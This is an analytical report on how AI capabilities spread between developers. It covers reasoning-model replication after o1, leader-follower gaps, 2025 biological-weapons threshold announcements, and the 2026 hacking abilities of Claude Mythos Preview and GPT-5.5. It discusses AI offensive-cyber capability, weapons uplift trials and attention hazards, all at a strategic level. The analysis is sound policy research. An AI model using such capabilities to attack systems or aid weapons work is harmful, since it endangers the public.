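OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on 12 September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. Two charts showed o1's accuracy climbing as OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning and as it spent longer thinking about each problem. The charts had no figures for computing power, so a rival could see that both methods improved accuracy but not how much computing they took.

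OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, a choice it attributed partly to competitive advantage. It did publish the full reasoning for a few sample problems. Each example read as one continuous train of thought with false starts and corrections, which was a small clue to the training method.

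The clue left researchers unsure how o1 worked. Many suspected it used an explicit search procedure, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of steps much as a chess program explores moves. Others thought a second model graded every step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported trying both ideas without success. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI complained in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025) that until DeepSeek published its method, researchers had no founding paper to work from, only "potentially misleading blog posts".

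### The models that followed

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite, ten weeks after o1 and reported scores near o1-preview's in competition mathematics. Other reasoning models followed soon after.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
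| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

Some of these dates are for previews and others for finished products, and the models were not equally good. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* judged R1 mostly a little weaker than o1, though well ahead of models from any other company on many tasks. OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

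R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, so neither company can have learned from the other's release. Both used plain reinforcement learning, without tree search or step-by-step grading. Since they reached the same simple recipe independently in the same four months, they were probably responding to something they shared. Both had seen o1, but they had also read the same literature and had strong language models ready at about the same time.

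In *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot's researchers described reinforcement learning as a promising way to keep improving language models, but added that earlier published work had not produced competitive results (Kimi Team, 2025). This hints that they had seen it as a well-known approach that nobody had yet shown to be worth a large investment. However, they wrote this when they already knew the outcome, and they had a reason to present their own results as new.

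### What DeepSeek had before o1

DeepSeek had published the algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one problem and each answer receives a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

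If two answers out of eight are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The older standard method needs a separate model to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group instead, which saves memory and computing power.

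If all eight answers are wrong, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem. The algorithm therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will produce at least one right answer in a group of 16 answers only 15 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance, it will do so 97 per cent of the time. A moderate improvement in the starting model can turn a method that hardly works into one that works well.

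Better starting models are a serious alternative explanation for the whole wave of reasoning models. DeepSeek released V3, the model it trained R1 from, only in December 2024. Lambert suspected that the same training would have failed on older models, whose training text contained fewer worked examples of following instructions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise wrote that several companies could now produce reasoning models if they started from a strong model. If starting models had only just become good enough, several developers would have succeeded in late 2024 or early 2025 even if OpenAI had said nothing.

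Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Second Thoughts that reinforcement learning for reasoning had been a clear direction for some time, and that DeepSeek's 2024 papers showed the company pursuing it. DeepSeek's use of the GRPO algorithm is, on its own, only modest support for this. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek probably chose GRPO because its software already supported it, and such details mattered less than the problems and rewards. The February paper does establish that DeepSeek had the staff and tools to move quickly.

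Ten weeks is a short time to form a team, build the software, find a workable recipe and train a model good enough to release, so some of the work behind R1-Lite very likely began before September. DeepSeek has not said when it started, and Second Thoughts guessed that serious work on R1 itself began after o1's announcement.

### Copying from o1

A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the leader's answers. OpenAI made this harder, but not impossible, by hiding o1's reasoning. Late in 2024, academic researchers trained an ordinary model on a few tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1, and it beat o1-preview on the American olympiad qualifying exam. They warned that other teams claiming to have replicated o1 were doing the same thing without admitting it. The researchers followed o1 about as quickly as DeepSeek did, but their result shows only how quickly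 someone can copy a model already on sale.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. *Nature* published a reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3 had learned from the web, which by then contained plenty of AI-generated text. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial directly.

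Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure either, but pointed out that other laboratories had since obtained high performance with the published recipe. Secret copying is therefore not needed to explain R1's performance, though it remains possible. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, directly from V3's base model, and it reasoned well, though it sometimes switched languages halfway through. The finished R1 went through four stages: training on a few thousand filtered examples to make its working readable, large-scale reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 selected answers, and a last round of reinforcement learning for general helpfulness. Outside data could have helped at several points in this process, but R1-Zero suggests that the central ability did not depend on it.

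Distillation is a much bigger problem when judging developers that produced reasoning models after January 2025. DeepSeek released R1's weights and let users see its full reasoning. It also showed that small models trained on R1's answers did better than it expected them to do with their own reinforcement learning. A developer that produced a reasoning model in the spring of 2025 might have rediscovered the method, followed DeepSeek's paper or trained on R1's answers, and we can't tell which from the follow time alone.

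### How much the proof of concept contributed

_Second Thoughts_ raises the central question of why none of the larger companies had added reasoning to a good language model first, if doing so was easy enough for a company with 100 to 150 engineers to manage within months. OpenAI had worked on the problem for years, rumours about its progress had leaked under the names Q* and Strawberry, and every major developer would have liked to be first.

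Hendrycks thought that OpenAI's proof of concept was the main influence on its rivals. It convinced companies that the approach could be extremely effective, and they formed teams to replicate it. He also said that some details had slipped out in conversations among researchers in San Francisco, including which dead ends to avoid, and that knowing them made replication much easier. Someone who heard at a party that tree search was a waste of time, for example, had learned something about the method.

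Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar point in December 2024, writing that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since a cheaper competitor was drawing attention at the time.

The costs fit this account fairly well. DeepSeek put R1's own training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, while outside estimates of R1's full development cost ran up to about $10 million. OpenAI's spending on o1 is unknown, but Second Thoughts guessed it was hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A follower that knows a solution exists and roughly where to look can skip most of the failed experiments, so the news of o1 may have made R1 cheaper to develop as well as more certain to succeed. Better public research and the small scale of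 the first reasoning models also lowered the cost. Amodei called this a temporary crossover point that would end once leaders spent much more on the new kind of training.

Google released a reasoning model 98 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and Anthropic took 165 days, although both had more money than DeepSeek. But Hendrycks assumed in January 2025 that almost every major developer already had a model at o1's level internally and was waiting a month or two for costs to fall. Anthropic may also have lacked the servers to offer a model that needs so much computation per answer. If so, the later release dates reflect commercial choices and are weak evidence of when these companies learned to build a reasoning model.

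Lambert drew a general lesson from R1, writing in Interconnects that new technical recipes do not usually protect a company for long, because "the motivation of a proof of concept or leaks normally get the knowledge out". The history of o1 gives this some support, since OpenAI kept its recipe secret and a workable version was still public in 130 days. But leaks and the motivation from a proof of concept call for different responses from a company with something dangerous to protect. Better security might stop a leak, whereas only concealing the result would remove the motivation. Lambert's rule is also based on recipes that did get out, and one that nobody replicated would be much harder to notice.

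My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it gave o1 the whole credit or none.

DeepSeek had the algorithm and the staff before September 2024 and gained a strong enough starting model in December, so it would probably have built something like R1 within another year or so even without o1. The o1 announcement most likely changed how much of its limited computing power the company devoted to reasoning, and how soon.

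DeepSeek's publication of R1 reached many more people than o1's announcement had. o1 had mainly helped companies that already had a strong language model and could search for the method themselves, whereas R1 provided the model, the training method and visible reasoning. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Meta reportedly set up several "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's models. The response to R1 was also a strong sign that such models were valuable. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's store, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20 per cent, and other Chinese companies then put new effort into models of this kind.

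### The usual gap between leaders and followers

Whether 130 days is fast depends on how far apart developers normally are. Most measurements of that gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their owners' servers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method favours open models, because one counts as level if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the gap to six months.

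Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and a simpler method, counting back from each open model's release to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. *How far behind are open models?* separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
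| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that followers tune their models to the public tests. Release dates also make followers seem closer behind than they are. Leading American companies sometimes hold a finished model for months, while Chinese companies release theirs faster, as Lambert noted in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*. The gap also varies by subject, and in hacking ability it was six to seven months in October 2026.

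The leading companies are closer to one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and less than eight weeks later, by 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had equalled its score on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Argon was still behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared the top spot, and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, eight points above Argon (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

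By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. OpenAI had kept secret how it trained o1, but this new kind of training still spread at about the speed of routine improvements. Secrecy gave OpenAI little extra time, and the dramatic announcement did not prompt an unusually quick response.

These ordinary gaps already reflect developers' influence on one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader. It cites an estimate by the policy institute IFP that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap, which leaves roughly the seven months that Epoch AI measured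 between Chinese and American models.

The 13-month figure is rough. At the rates that Pilz and colleagues cited for image classification, a sixteenfold disadvantage would take about 26 months to overcome. IFP also had little evidence on distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Lambert has argued in Interconnects that the focus on distillation overlooks another advantage of following: leading companies pay enormous sums for new training problems and datasets, which followers later buy at a steep discount.

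If a Chinese developer matches an American result after four to seven months, or Google matches Anthropic within two, the lag is typical and would not show that a particular announcement had made a difference. The clearest sign that an announcement had served as an existence proof would be a developer starting work on a capability it had not been pursuing at all.

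## Biological weapons thresholds in 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models might be able to help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. None of them had set out to build that ability. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the skills that make a model useful to medical researchers, such as reasoning about biological data, could also help someone with little expertise recreate a biological threat. A developer that makes its general models better at science will therefore approach the threshold whether or not it hears that a rival has crossed it. This makes a common cause a more likely explanation for the three announcements than it would be in a race for one particular result.

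### Three announcements in ten weeks

Anthropic was the first developer to apply stricter safeguards, releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on 22 May. Its policy required these safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the relevant threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

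The safeguards include automatic filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large files, extracting them would take a long time, giving the company a better chance of noticing. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, so they offer less assurance against a government trying to copy the model.

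OpenAI followed 56 days later, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the new reasoning model had reached an alert threshold, an early warning of a more dangerous level. A model at that level could significantly assist an attacker with few resources and substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind needed further study to determine whether Deep Think had reached that level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

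| Date in 2025 | Developer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not need ASL-3, but near-future models might |
| 25 February | OpenAI | Current models are close to High, and OpenAI expects to cross soon |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 gets ASL-3 as a precaution |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Upcoming models will reach High, though o3 remains below it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent counts as High as a precaution |
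| 1 August | Google DeepMind | Deep Think has reached the alert threshold |

### What OpenAI already expected

OpenAI appears to have concluded that this capability was near before Anthropic's announcement, rather than because of it. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published 86 days before Anthropic's step, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It expected them to cross the threshold soon and was already increasing its investment in safeguards. By 18 June it had built early versions of those safeguards into several models, including o3.

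Anthropic had made its own forecast at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one day before OpenAI's. It then began preparing ASL-3 for later models, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The forecasts were too close together to be likely to have influenced each other, and both companies were probably extrapolating from similar test results on similar models.

OpenAI also had most of the ability already. ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, and an early version of o3 powered the deep research tool that OpenAI had released in February. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed about as well as o3 except on tasks that benefit from searching and comparing many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of 350 virology questions, the agent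 scored no higher than earlier models.

Between February and July, OpenAI changed how it classified a model close to the threshold. In February it rated a model "on the cusp" as medium risk. In July it treated a somewhat better one as High, reasoning that a series of small gains can add up to crossing the threshold even if none of them looks decisive.

Anthropic's example may have influenced that decision. It had shown that a developer could declare a precautionary crossing and still release the model, and had made a comparable launch with weaker safeguards harder to defend. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". But OpenAI's stated reason concerned its own models, and its April rewrite of its safety policy could also explain the change. Anthropic may have affected when and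 how OpenAI declared a crossing, but it could have done little to change what OpenAI expected its models to be able to do.

The evidence that Anthropic influenced Google DeepMind is no stronger. Google DeepMind said it ran a full round of tests because of the exceptional differences between Deep Think and earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It was already using alert thresholds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the one for hacking before Deep Think did. Ten weeks would also have been very little time to plan, train and test a new model in response to Anthropic's news.

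### Why a precautionary crossing is weak evidence

A developer that cannot rule a capability out has not demonstrated it. Suppose Anthropic was certain to apply ASL-3 if Opus 4 had the ability, and 70 per cent likely to apply it even if the model did not, because the tests were inconclusive. A rival that had thought the ability 50 per cent likely should then raise its estimate to only 59 per cent:

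0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.59

A rival that was already 90 per cent confident that crossing the threshold was feasible, as OpenAI may have been, should now be 93 per cent confident. A convincing demonstration would have raised its confidence to nearly 100 per cent.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later tested the ability more directly in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

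The participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys tacit knowledge of laboratory work better than text.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. More skilled users might have got better answers from the same models, and the models have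 improved since.

The trial therefore leaves open whether Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's threshold. But a rival that took the May announcement as proof would have concluded far more than the best evidence could support nine months later. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of the others. People believed in this capability more than the evidence justified, and an existence proof helps most when they believe in it too little.

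By 2026, developers were routinely releasing models that had reached the lower thresholds or might have. OpenAI had classed GPT-5's reasoning model as High in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and by June 2026 it was treating GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the same way. Google DeepMind had released Deep Think without settling whether the model had reached the company's own threshold.

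Anthropic's uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It launched the more widely available Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, noted how much it depended on tests that require a great deal of human work. Outsiders would find such tests hard to repeat. Rivals would learn more from a definite finding that a model had crossed the higher threshold than they did from the 2025 announcements, because even the leading developers are unsure whether their models have crossed it.

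### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

When a rival crosses a capability threshold, a developer can change what it does without changing what it thinks is feasible. Some safety policies let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has a similar model with weaker safeguards. The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found this reasoning, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen safety policies that AI organisations had published by October 2025.

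Anthropic's clause at that time allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then do so on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

OpenAI set itself more conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm that the rival had crossed the threshold, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind reserved the right to adjust its security for a model if publicly available models with weaker protection were at least as capable.

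Anthropic adopted its clause in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025, before either had declared a crossing in biology. A developer would normally use such a clause for a model it had already built or was about to release, so it would no longer doubt that such a model was feasible.

The argument for these clauses is somewhat persuasive. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a careful developer that puts strict safeguards on one more model may lose money and customers while preventing little harm.

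Williams and colleagues reply that a developer can seldom establish this. It would need to know how capable the rival's model was, and Anthropic could not settle that question even for its own Opus 4. It would also need to know how good the rival's safeguards were, and companies keep some of those secret. Attackers would also have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Some other harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model would add to them anyway.

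Small concessions can also accumulate. If six developers in turn each relaxed their safeguards enough to raise the total risk by 10 per cent, the total would be 77 per cent higher, although each could call its contribution small. One careless developer could set the standard for the whole industry by giving the others a reason to relax their safeguards. A company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards might find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

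These arguments concern what the clauses permit, not how companies have used them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards in the summer of 2025, after Anthropic did. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the July 2026 version still lets the company base arguments on the risks that other developers already impose.

### The al-Qaeda memo

An announcement that a model has crossed a biology threshold also reaches people who might want to misuse the model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model could help them, and a developer that announces that its model has crossed the threshold may give them that information.

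A message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, illustrates this kind of attention hazard. He wrote it on 15 April 1999 to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, after reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying in public that they were simple to make. A journalist found the message on a computer bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan.

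The two men started a small weapons programme the following month. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington.

The message is good evidence of what one leader believed, or wanted a colleague to believe, about the idea's origin, but weaker evidence that public warnings caused the programme. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda was reacting to an actual attack.

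Al-Qaeda already had a committee for such weapons, and Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. An analysis from the Jamestown Foundation suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear effort may have turned the group towards biological weapons. The warnings may therefore have steered a search already under way.

His enemies' attention to biological weapons led al-Zawahiri to believe they were easy to make. That belief was enough to make him try, but it was false for al-Qaeda. The programme began with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The group abandoned its laboratory when the invasion began in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had also failed with biological weapons, despite having far more money.

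To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind withheld the details of the attacks it considered when testing Deep Think. Such secrecy keeps specific information from attackers, but the announcement can still show them that a model may be worth trying.

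## Claude Mythos Preview and hacking ability in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled humans could still beat AI models at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The announcement included working examples, whereas when Anthropic tightened its biology safeguards in 2025, it could not say whether its model had the ability they were meant to contain.

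Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic expected other developers to have one before long.

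Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking, so Claude Mythos Preview did not formally cross one, but a rival could learn as much from its announcement as from a formal crossing. Anthropic also revealed a little about the method, saying that the hacking ability resulted from the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Any company already working on those skills could infer that it was on the right route. At least one rival frontier developer, Google, could also try the model directly.

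### What OpenAI was already doing

OpenAI had expected its models to become good at hacking. In February 2026 it released the first model it rated "High" for this ability, one level below "Critical", and opened a programme that gave vetted security workers access to less restricted models. By April its Codex Security tool, which searches software for flaws, had been running for about six months (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

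The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff on 24 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* identifies this stage as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud, and Altman expected to have a very strong model within a few weeks. OpenAI later released Spud as GPT-5.5.

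| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Altman tells staff that Spud's initial development is complete | −14 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 9 April | Axios reports that OpenAI is finalising a security product | 2 |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | 7 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
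| 7 May | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 122 |
| 1 September | OpenAI says Astra is Critical | 147 |

### Why sixteen days is too short

A training run that began after 7 April could not have produced GPT-5.5 by 23 April. The developer has to prepare the data and chips, pretrain the model, train it further to reason and follow instructions, and then test it. Meta's copy of GPT-3, a much smaller model, took 78 days even with a published description to work from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI collected comments from nearly 200 early users before the release, which must also have taken up part of the 16 days.

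OpenAI may have heard about Mythos before the announcement, because many of Anthropic's partners had already been using it for several weeks. Any influence could therefore have begun in March. But OpenAI had finished pretraining by 24 March, so it had almost certainly started pretraining before any such news could have reached it.

The announcement came during the last month of work on GPT-5.5, when OpenAI could still have added some training on hacking tasks, but nothing it has published suggests that it did. There is better evidence that OpenAI was working on safeguards. GPT-5.5 went to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April, but software developers had to wait for direct access until OpenAI added more protection against hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

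GPT-5.4-Cyber could have been ready much faster than a new model because it was a version of the existing GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI probably started work on it before Anthropic announced Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April, two days after the announcement, that OpenAI was finalising a security product for a small set of partners, which seems to have been GPT-5.4-Cyber. (Axios first said the product was OpenAI's next model, Spud, then corrected the report to say that the two were separate.) Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) presented GPT-5.4-Cyber as an answer to Anthropic, whose news might have brought the launch forward by some days or weeks.

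OpenAI planned to give access more widely than Anthropic, which had limited it to about 50 organisations. It would admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, using identity checks. Without mentioning Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes an April memo to staff in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature and said it encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

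Some critics suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. Dresser's memo also said that Anthropic had failed to acquire enough.

OpenAI's leaders would have learned little from the announcement about what was feasible if they thought Anthropic was exaggerating, but they could test their own almost finished model on similar tasks. Dresser complained about who should have the technology, which is compatible with believing that it works. OpenAI also had an interest in playing down a competitor's success, as Anthropic had in playing it up, so neither company's description is good evidence of what it privately believed.

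Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws better than its claim about Mythos's ability to find them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos was a large advance at exploiting flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos was also a large advance at finding them.

The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mythos's ability may explain only part of this rise, because Anthropic was also paying for an enormous search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

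The day after the announcement, the security company AISLE reported that widely available models could already find some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This test was probably easier than the original search, since the researchers knew which flaws they were looking for. A better comparison comes from curl, a data-transfer program. Experts and earlier AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

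Rivals' models could therefore already find flaws, at least in part. Exploiting them reliably was newer, and it is the ability that the announcement could most plausibly have shown to be possible.

### How close GPT-5.5 came

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided the first independent comparison. It gives models isolated security problems and places them in simulated networks, where they must complete a whole attack by themselves. One simulated attack, on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos was the first model to finish it.

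GPT-5.5 became the second model to reach Mythos's level. It scored 71.4 per cent on the hardest isolated problems and Mythos scored 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4 per cent. AISI's first report had given Mythos 73 per cent on expert problems, and the 4.4-point difference between its two figures for Mythos is larger than the difference between the two models.

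AISI then also tested a newer version of Mythos. The table combines the results, including those from a second simulation in which the target is an industrial control system.

| Test | Mythos, version first tested | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert problems | 68.6% | not reported | 71.4% |
| Corporate network, 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
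| Industrial control system | not solved | 3 of 10 | not solved |

Ten attempts per model are too few to establish which is better. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good and completed the corporate simulation nine times between them, a split of six to three or wider would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The simulations also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores don't measure how either model would do against a well-protected company.

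Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index and found a wider gap. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with a range of one to five months.

Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons used different versions of Mythos. AISI first tested an early internal version, and GPT-5.5 was close to it. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was considerably stronger. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI had therefore matched an early version of Mythos but was still some way behind the one Anthropic had announced.

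Epoch AI's figures also give a rough estimate of when OpenAI would have caught up without the announcement's influence. On 7 April, Mythos was at a level the trend would reach in early November. A developer that stayed two to three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would reach that level between early August and early September. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and confirmed it on 1 September. The close match is partly luck, given such wide ranges, but OpenAI did not need to speed up to get there when it did.

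### An advance shared by two companies

AISI saw the hacking ability of both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of general improvement in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. It took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the advance was not specific to one model.

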